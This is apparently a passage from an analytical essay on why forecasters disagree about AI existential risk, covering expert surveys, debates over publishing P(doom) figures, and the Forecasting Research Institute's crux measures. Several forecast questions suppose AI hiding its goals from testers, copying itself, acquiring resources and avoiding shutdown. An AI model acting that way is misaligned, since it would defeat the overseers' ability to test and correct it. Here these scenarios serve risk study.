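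The size of the change is harder to justify. A fall from 25% to 6% cuts the odds by a factor of five, while the researchers in the question need only have halved their estimates. Suppose each researcher is twice as likely to have a change of mind if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. If the three changes are independent, they cut the odds by a factor of eight, and the estimate falls from 25% to 4%. But the researchers work in the same small field and read the same papers. If all three are reacting to one result, their changes may be little more evidence than a single change, which would lower the estimate only to 14%. The median answer is closer to 4%, so some participants may have counted the same evidence several times. They may also have imagined a discovery so reassuring that one researcher's change of mind would have justified the whole fall.

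Deference also depends on how people choose whom to trust. If a forecaster worried about catastrophe chose researchers to trust partly because they agreed with her, their agreement is weak evidence that she is right. If they later change their minds, that should be stronger evidence, because she didn't choose them for that view. But a skeptic who chose the same way will follow different researchers, and may not hear about the change or may not care.

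### Are the skeptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

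The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters overlapped somewhat. Since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

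Many respondents didn't know the standard vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

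Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That is possible, but the survey can't establish it. The correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and skepticism accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Much of the correlation could also come from the safety researchers alone, who knew the terms and averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics.

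The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. Field's claim does not follow from the data, and neither does the claim a skeptic could make by the same reasoning, that worry comes from not knowing enough engineering.

Field ran one small experiment, giving each respondent one of four readings at random. The readings included a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect. The skeptics in the 2023 study are better evidence on this point, because they knew the arguments, including instrumental convergence, and still weren't persuaded.

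The survey is also consistent with motivated reasoning. On the same five-point scale, people who wanted superhuman AI soon averaged 3.4 for the claim that we can always turn AI off, while people who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Those who want the technology may persuade themselves that it is safe, but people without this bias would also want it sooner if they thought they could turn it off.

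### Which arguments people get to hear

Someone can fairly weigh every argument they hear and still end up with a distorted view, because other people decided which arguments to look for and pass on. People who find AI catastrophe plausible are more likely to take jobs studying it, and some spend years working out how it could happen. Most people who find it silly work on something else, and few write careful rebuttals. As a result, there would be more arguments for worry, and they would be better developed, even if the risk were small. In an AI company's product team, the selection may well favor reassuring arguments instead.

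Suppose there are ten good arguments for catastrophe and ten equally good ones against, and that each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who heard all twenty would end up with the same estimate they started with. But suppose Ann has heard only the eight arguments for and three against that her friends have found, while Bob's friends have found the reverse. If both start at 5%, Ann ends at 29% and Bob at 0.7%, though neither has misjudged any argument they heard. To correct for this, each would have to ask how many good arguments their friends would have found if the opposite view were true.

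The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. Blake complained that the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". Rosenberg and colleagues also quote Peter McCluskey, a participant in the 2022 tournament. He had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

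Hearing more from one side doesn't always move people towards it. Before the 2023 study began, its organisers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and other material recommended by the foundation's staff. The organisers also held question sessions with experts on AI risk, which most of the skeptics attended. The skeptics' median forecast hardly changed. They may have discounted the material because of its source, or they may have found the arguments weak.

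### The dispute over "more than 10%"

If so much of a forecast is intuition, publishing it as a number may be misleading. This became a public argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave his forecast of more than 10% within a decade. Gold (2026) replied in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear such a figure from the head of alignment science at a leading company will take it for an expert's evidence-based estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could compare earlier outbreaks and reason from known biological mechanisms, but nobody has anything similar for AI extinction.

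Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs and update them. He objects to announcing them in public, when people could describe the danger without a number. He also points out that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. That is a weaker criticism, because nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and another twenty years in computing wouldn't have changed that.

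Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

- **Counting past cases.** An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI extinction, they think every proposed reference class says nothing about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.
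- **Calculating from a theory.** In one story Sherlock Holmes gives exactly two-thirds as the chance of catching a thief, because he has worked out what the thief is looking for and how. Scientists can do something similar for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical. No theory of AI and society is nearly that good.
- **Trusting the forecaster's judgment.** We might rely on someone who can't explain a number but has often been right. But success on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction, and extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score.

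Scoring would do little to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Humanity's survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.11, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion about past data. There have been too few deaths from AI to extrapolate a trend from them. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people are worried about.

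Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using these numbers. A state that restricts the release of open models, for example, burdens people who would have used them, and it should be able to give those people a justification they could reasonably accept. When they republished the essay in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor said they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and thinks its work is extremely valuable. They want policymakers to know that no tested method produced the numbers, but they don't expect worried researchers to stop giving them.

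Defenders of explicit numbers generally define probability differently from their critics. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), said the essay was based on a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian thinking. For a Bayesian, a probability measures how confident someone is, and people can be more or less confident about an event that has never happened. This definition explains what Hubinger's number means, but it doesn't give other people a reason to agree with it.

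Hickman (2024), who was working at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies on more practical grounds in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numbers let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. They can also be used alongside scenarios and other descriptions of the future, Hickman argues. A record of predictions about AI progress can't directly test a forecast of extinction, but forecasts of smaller disasters might help. Harford describes a new project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts at the lower end. The systems put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

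Leaving numbers out also makes disagreement harder to see. Gus, the skeptic, said a 1% risk is a high risk. If he and Hubinger had both warned of "a high risk" of extinction, they would have seemed to agree, although their estimates might differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger is also a judgment about probabilities that no tested method supports.

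The critics seem right that "more than 10%" shouldn't persuade anybody on its own, but that is more a reason to ask Hubinger how he reached the number than a reason for him to withhold it. Harford worries that people will trade numbers without discussing the reasoning behind them. He recalls planners at a large computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether mainframes, which the company sold, or laptops would meet it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left them unprepared.

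### Reporting the evidence for and against

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, recommends reporting Belief and Plausibility alongside a probability and uses a die to show how the three differ. In the example, you have seen only three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you judge by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

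To do the same for AI, an expert divides their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

The amount of ignorance affects how easily new evidence can move a forecast of 10%:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
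|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the evidence is nearly complete | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Thinks almost nothing is known | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 99.1% | 10% |

The second expert's probability is much more sensitive to small changes in N. If N rises by 0.009, to 0.018, the probability falls to about 5%. Adding the same amount to the first expert's N and subtracting it from C would lower the probability only to 9.1%.

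The skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief. Lohn gives both a C of 0.0005. If the skeptics' N is 0.4995, their probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, and if the concerned group's N is 0.0015, theirs is 25%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the participants' comments suggest that the two groups' Beliefs also differed, since the concerned group saw the fate of less intelligent species as evidence for extinction.

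When an analyst combines several experts, the result depends on the rule used and on how the experts assign their remaining confidence. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe, 68% for agreement on no catastrophe, and 29% for conflict. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Another, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had instead assigned the rest to ignorance, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

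Lohn admits that the wide variation in answers is an important shortcoming, and that we should be as suspicious of experts' figures for the strength of evidence as of their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that asking for both figures replaces one guess with two. Both guesses would still have been useful in Hubinger's case, because they would have shown whether he had strong reasons to expect extinction or just few reasons to rule it out.

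## How cruxes are found and measured

A double crux is a question whose answer would change the views of both people in an argument. People who have debated AI for years can usually list dozens of disagreements, but settling most of them would not change either person's forecast. A conversation about Hubinger's reasons would be more productive if he and a skeptic first worked out which reasons matter to both of them.

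The Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, has taught a technique for finding double cruxes. Duncan Sabien, who worked there, wrote the best-known description of it. Suppose one person believes a claim, A, and another doesn't. They look for a more concrete claim, B, that they also disagree about. The believer should be ready to give up A if B turns out to be false, and the doubter should be ready to accept A if B turns out to be true. They can then set A aside and investigate B.

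Ann and Bob might do it like this:

1. They state the disagreement precisely. Ann gives AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and Bob gives it 1%.
2. Each privately writes down what would change that number. Ann would fall to 5% if she knew that developers' tests could expose a model that was hiding its goals. Bob would rise to 10% if he knew that such a model could pass them.
3. They compare lists and find an overlap: whether tests can expose a model that hides its goals. Bob thinks they can, and Ann thinks they can't.
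4. Each imagines hearing the answer and checks whether the number really moves. Bob pictures a model fooling its testers and notices that he wouldn't mind if it were too weak to do any damage. They narrow the question to models that could run a company's computer network unaided.
5. They look for evidence, or they treat the new question as a disagreement of its own and start again.

Researchers can work on Ann and Bob's new question now, for example by training a model to hide a goal and asking a separate team to find it. The imagining in step 4 is probably the weakest part of the technique, because people aren't especially good at predicting what would change their minds. Many people's forecasts also don't depend on a single claim. If Ann's 20% came from fifteen separate considerations, losing any one might lower it only to 18%. In such cases, it helps to measure how much each question matters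 instead of asking whether it is a crux.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

In its conditional trees project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to arrange AI experts' forecasts in a branching diagram that would be as informative as possible about AI risk. Each branch is one answer to a question, and the most useful next question can differ between branches. In an invented example, a forecaster first asks whether AI will be able to do most AI research by 2030, and gives that a 25% chance.

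- If it can, she next wants to know whether evaluators will catch it resisting shutdown (20%). She puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they do and 15% if they don't.
- If it can't, she next wants to know whether investment in AI will collapse (40%). She puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% if it does and 8% if it doesn't.

Her overall forecast is the average over the four endpoints:

0.25 × (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15%) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 8%) = 10%

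A tree shows how a combination of answers would change a forecast. The 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants can't show this because it examined questions one at a time. Adding up its results for separate questions wouldn't work either, because many of the questions overlap.

Rosenberg's team and its participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and also considered some from the conditional trees project. Every two weeks the team turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into quick forecasting questions, 33 in all, on which participants spent around ten minutes each. The team then rewrote the best candidates more rigorously as four in-depth questions, which took about an hour each. All but one of the 37 questions would resolve by 2030.

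For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen, P(C), and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did, P(U|C). They had already given their overall probability of catastrophe, P(U). FRI worked out the remaining number from those three:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Some people gave sets of probabilities that were mathematically impossible. For example, someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, must give catastrophe at least a 5% chance overall, so they can't answer 1%. FRI asked people to revise such answers and eventually discarded only 13 of 647 sets as impossible or highly implausible, though the remaining sets could still include careless answers.

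Most participants seem to have treated the event as evidence about what kind of world they were in, as well as a cause of what came next. Someone might expect a new safety law to reduce the danger and still become more worried on hearing that Congress had passed it, because something alarming had probably persuaded Congress to act.

### What an answer is worth to one person

FRI measured how much a question mattered to one person by its value of information (VOI), which is how much that person expects the answer to change their forecast. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when someone is sure of the outcome and highest at 50%:

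H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

VOI is the entropy of the main question now, minus the entropy the person expects to be left with after learning the answer to the crux:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

FRI's appendix instead defines VOI as the average KL divergence between a person's new forecast and their old one, but the two definitions give the same number. The logarithms are base 10.

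In FRI's example, Alice gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The entropy of her forecast, which measures her uncertainty, is now 0.2173. Seeing the behaviour would raise it to 0.2575, because 28% is closer to an even chance, and not seeing it would lower it to 0.1887. The average of these two values, weighted by the chance she gives each outcome, is 0.2128. The value of information (VOI) is the expected drop in entropy, which is 0.0045.

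The answer to the most informative question possible would remove all of Alice's uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so that question would be worth 0.2173. The question about copying and shutdown is worth 2.1% of that.

Alice had found a good crux by the study's standards, even though its figure was only 2.1%. Her forecast after a "yes" would be nearly twice her forecast after a "no". The percentage is low because she would remain very unsure in either case.

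The maximum VOI depends heavily on a person's initial probability of catastrophe. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. Raw VOI is therefore a poor way to compare a skeptic with a concerned participant, and the percentage of the maximum is a fairer measure.

VOI also gives little weight to events that a person thinks are very unlikely, however much they would change the forecast. FRI calls such events red flags if they would raise the forecast and green flags if they would lower it. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first, but gave this a 0.25% chance. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 2% if experts came to accept a solution in principle to the alignment problem, but gave this a 5% chance. People often mean events like these when they talk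 about cruxes in ordinary conversation. A government deciding in advance what should trigger an emergency response might reasonably care more about red flags than about VOI.

### What each group wanted to know

The table gives the median VOI of some of the top-ranked questions, as a percentage of each person's maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
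| Two major powers fight a declared war lasting at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
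| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Besides whether trusted peers would change their minds, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. The skeptics wanted to know about deadly technology and real cases of AI seeking power, which fits their view that killing all humans is hard and that AI won't seek power by default.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that, apart from the questions about trusted people, the two groups' top cruxes don't overlap at all. This is true of the lists they print, which rank questions by raw value of information (VOI). But when questions are ranked by percentage of the maximum VOI, the question about evaluators comes second for the skeptics and near the top for the concerned group, so the groups share at least one important uncertainty.

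For 17 of the 37 questions the median skeptic's VOI was zero, meaning that at least half of those who answered wouldn't change their forecast at all. The same was true of seven questions in the concerned group. Six questions were worth nothing to the median person on either side:

- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI working alone would write several published review articles and several top-ten apps
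- whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems
- whether AI would become a much higher priority for one US party's voters than for the other's
- whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation

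People constantly argue about several of these topics. More than half of each group thought near-term growth had little to do with the danger, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI. Others blamed the wording of the questions. Ume, a concerned participant, thought instrumental convergence would be easy to demonstrate in a paper, so she would learn little from four such papers. Both groups still considered instrumental convergence important to the overall risk, so a zero may reflect a badly designed question about an important topic.

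The question with the highest value for the concerned group, at 8.93% of the maximum, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

Two concerned participants drew opposite conclusions from the question. Vincent thought that growth on this scale would be a sign of AI powerful enough to do great harm. His forecast would be 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had managed to control very powerful systems. Her forecast would be 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. Their answers imply overall forecasts of about 30% for Vincent and 10% for Stella.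 Their forecasts would be 59 points apart if explosive growth happened, but only about six points apart if it didn't, and in that case Stella's would be higher.

FRI also looked at each person's best question. The median score on these questions was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. A concerned participant with a forecast of 25% would get a score of about 5.3% from an event with a 20% chance of happening if their forecast would fall to 6% when the event happened and rise to 30% when it didn't.

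With only 11 people in each group, some of these rankings are due to chance. To see how many, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the same participants, allowing repeats, and reranked the questions each time. The concerned group's top two questions, on economic growth and on alignment researchers, stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question, on superforecasters, beat any given rival in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the rest of their ranking was mostly due to chance.

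### Whether an answer would narrow the gap

The answer to a question can change two people's forecasts a lot and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD) to measure how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters. VOD is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one, whose answer is expected to widen the gap.

FRI measures the distance between two forecasts by asking what each person would gain in log score, a standard measure of accuracy, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives

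D(p, q) = (p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it takes account of both ways of measuring the disagreement. Then

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes". FRI gets it by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

In an ideal case from the report, two forecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would raise their forecasts to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and lower them to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would, on average, remove 99.3% of the gap between their forecasts.

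No real question came close, but the best one was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question with Blake, a skeptic who put the chance at 15%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 31.5%.

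| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The geometric mean of their odds puts the probability of a "yes" at 22.2%. The expected distance is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, which is 5.35% less than 0.493. This matches the published figure.

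The report also says that the gap is expected to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but weighting 30.3 and 19.2 by the same probabilities gives about 21.7, a fall of 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have calculated the 5.35% on the log scale and then subtracted it from the gap in percentage points. The same pattern appears in the pair they use to illustrate divergence, where the report has the expected gap growing from 30 points to 33.1, or 10.33%, while direct weighting gives 32.9. The error is small and doesn't affect the ranking of the questions.

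The choice of w matters much more. If w is Yael's own 31.5%, the expected distance is 0.494, so she should expect the answer to bring her no closer to Blake. If w is Blake's 15%, the expected distance is 0.445, a fall of nearly 10%. The published reduction of 5.35% is a compromise between these two expectations.

VOD can never be positive for two people who agree on how likely the crux is, if their forecasts are consistent. Each must expect their own forecast to stay the same on average after learning the answer. When both give the same probabilities to "yes" and "no", any expected narrowing of the gap between their forecasts from one answer is at least cancelled by widening from the other. To expect to converge, they have to disagree about how likely each answer is, which means at least one of them will be more surprised than they expect. Sabien's technique also requires the two people to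 disagree about B.

### Questions that unite and questions that divide

FRI calculated the VOD of every question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the median share of the distance that each answer was expected to remove. A minus sign means the distance was expected to grow.

| Event | Expected reduction |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 5.35% |
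| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 2.81% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war lasting at least a year | 2.11% |
| The computing power needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold in a month | 1.43% |
| International agreements halt AI capabilities research for six months | −1.48% |
| Experts accept a solution in principle to the alignment problem | −1.95% |
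| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year before 2070 | −5.34% |
| The US carries out at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | −10.33% |

The question about evaluators was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both its quick and in-depth versions. The runner-up, on whether AI would write and deploy better AI software without being asked, was best for seven pairs.

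Even so, most of the expected narrowing between the two groups would come from the concerned group becoming less worried. The median skeptic gave a "yes" a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%, so both expected a "no". After a "no", the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 22.8%, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities, while the skeptics' would stay at about 0.1%. A "yes" would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, to 1%, but they thought a "yes" so unlikely that this hardly affects the expected result.

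This also explains much of the table. The skeptics would barely move in percentage points whatever happened, so changes in the gap come mostly from the concerned person's forecast. Skeptics also tend to think dramatic events are less likely, which makes w lower than the concerned person's own estimate and gives more weight to a "no". A "no" narrows the gap if the event would have been bad news, because it reassures the concerned person, but widens the gap if the event would have been good news, such as a solution to alignment, because it worries them.

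The two versions of the policy question fit this explanation. Both asked about twelve ideas for US policy that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had listed, and the concerned group would have found their adoption reassuring. The quick version required four of the twelve. The skeptics' median was 15% and the concerned group's was 65%, and the question was strongly divergent. The in-depth version required five, which should be harder, yet the skeptics' median rose to 50%. The concerned group's fell to 36%, and the expected effect on the gap shrank to 0.05%. The rise among skeptics is hard to justify and suggests that the ten-minute answers can be quite unreliable.

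For the most divergent question, the typical pair was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, at one in a billion. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if alignment researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire's wouldn't change either way. The only participant who started at one in a billion later said that figure was a typo for one in a million, but correcting it only raises the expected widening from 10.3% to 10.8%.

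People on the same side also disagreed about what it would mean if the evaluators found these abilities. Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%. She thought that a dangerous model with these abilities would probably hide them, so a model that showed them openly was probably on humanity's side. Five other concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points. Among the skeptics, Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% because he thought such systems would be hard to control. James was unimpressed, partly because a model might only just meet the criteria and partly because people would respond by improving their safeguards.

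FRI also calculated how much each group should expect the other to learn, by combining one group's probability of a "yes" with how much the other group would change its forecast in response to the answer. Using the concerned group's probabilities, the evaluators' question is about 120 times as informative for the skeptics as the skeptics expect, and it rises from eighth to second among the questions that might change their minds. The skeptics can disagree only by insisting that the event is very unlikely, and both sides could bet on that.

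### Finding cruxes with software

Language models can now help search for cruxes in what people have already said. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* describes a system that breaks each speaker's argument in podcast interviews into a chain of premises. The system sorts the premises by type and fills in any that the speaker left unstated. It had to fill in premises for 76% of the conclusions it found.

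The system then compares chains that lead to opposite conclusions and looks for claims that can't both be true. Some of these clashes are root disagreements, and others would disappear if people settled the root ones. For example, Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that AI assistants would protect people from manipulative AI, much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. The system found that they agree on the current state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be. Their root disagreements are about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures.

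The system compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified 82% as having contradictory conclusions. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships. People on opposite sides of the debate about jobs were often talking about different things.

According to *Why They Disagree*, this lets onlookers learn much of what an adversarial collaboration would show about where people disagree, without needing those people to take part. That seems right for the general kinds of disagreement, since FRI also found that forecasts and causal beliefs mattered more than values. But a contradiction between two premises isn't necessarily a crux. LeCun might give up his claim about AI assistants and keep his conclusion, particularly since he has three separate arguments for it. Nobody asked him for the conditional forecasts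 that VOI requires, and he may not hold the premises that the software filled in.

An interactive map of assumptions that appeared online in 2026 splits the future into branches, such as whether the danger comes from one AI system or several, and whether the system knows what it is doing. Users enter their own probability for each branch, and the map calculates an overall risk. To compare two people, it replaces one person's answers with the other's, one branch at a time, and shows how much the overall risk changes.

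The same method works on Carlsmith's six premises. His 2021 figures multiply to 5.1%, while the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%. Replacing his 40% for disempowerment with their 5% would lower his total to 0.6%, which removes most of the gap. Replacing his 65% for timelines with their 80% would raise his total to 6.3%, further from their conclusion. This comparison is quick and identifies which assumption to argue about, but it doesn't suggest any event that might settle the argument. It also depends on the branches someone chose. Some early users of the map said it left out questions they considered decisive, such as how suddenly AI will improve and whether governments will agree to a ban.

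Language models can also help people who disagree design a test together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), used them in a dispute between psychologists. People shown a set of faces tend to overestimate how many belong to an ethnic minority, and the two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate more when the group is also a minority in their own community. The models organised the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. Participants did overestimate more when the group was a minority in their own community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

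Mellers and colleagues didn't compare AI-assisted adversarial collaboration with the same process without AI, so the psychologists might have done just as well without it. The psychologists also had a question that an experiment could answer directly. People who disagree about AI catastrophe could use the same tools to organise their claims and draft tests, but they would still need to find a smaller question and agree in advance to learn from its answer.

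## What cruxes can and cannot settle

Participants in the 2023 study searched hard for cruxes, but resolving the best one they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

### How far a skeptic can expect to move

The martingale property requires a person's forecast today to equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts she might hold later. A skeptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% must therefore give less than a 10% chance that her forecast will be above 1% in 2030. A 10% chance would push the average above 0.1% even if her forecast fell to zero in every other case. In general, someone whose forecast is p can give at most a p/x chance that it will later reach x.

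The rule limits skeptics much more than concerned participants. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance to ever reaching 25%, while someone at 25% can, without contradiction, give a 75% chance to falling to 0.1%. A person whose current forecast is p can expect it to move, up or down, by an average of at most 2p(1 − p), which is 0.2 percentage points for the skeptic and 37.5 for the concerned participant.

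The cap applies only to what the skeptic expects beforehand. She can give a 0.2% chance to an event that would raise her forecast to 40%, and if it happens, she should raise it that far. Someone who gives the same event a 25% chance can expect the skeptic's forecast to average about 10% once they know whether it happened, a hundred times what the skeptic expects.

Rosenberg and colleagues cite this rule as one reason the skeptics' expected updates were small, but it doesn't seem to have been the main one. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe to 1% if evaluators had found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a person could consistently have given that finding up to a 10% chance, but the median answer was 1%. For two escalating disasters caused by AI, the limit was about 8% and the median answer was 0.25%. These medians may come from different people,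 but the differences are large. Most skeptics apparently expected small updates because they thought nothing alarming would happen by 2030.

### What 2030 can show about 2100

Questions that resolve by 2030 cover only the first seven of the 77 years in the study's main forecast. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the twenty-second century or later. Someone who expects the danger to arrive that late learns little if nothing alarming happens in the 2020s.

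Even people with much shorter timelines can struggle to find a useful question about the next few years. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams and Carlini published in Asterisk that November.

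Both teams thought AI might outscore the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high benchmark scores are weak evidence for either view. Both also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Neither team expected "strong AGI" (systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper) before 2029. Kokotajlo's team only barely agreed, since its three members' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

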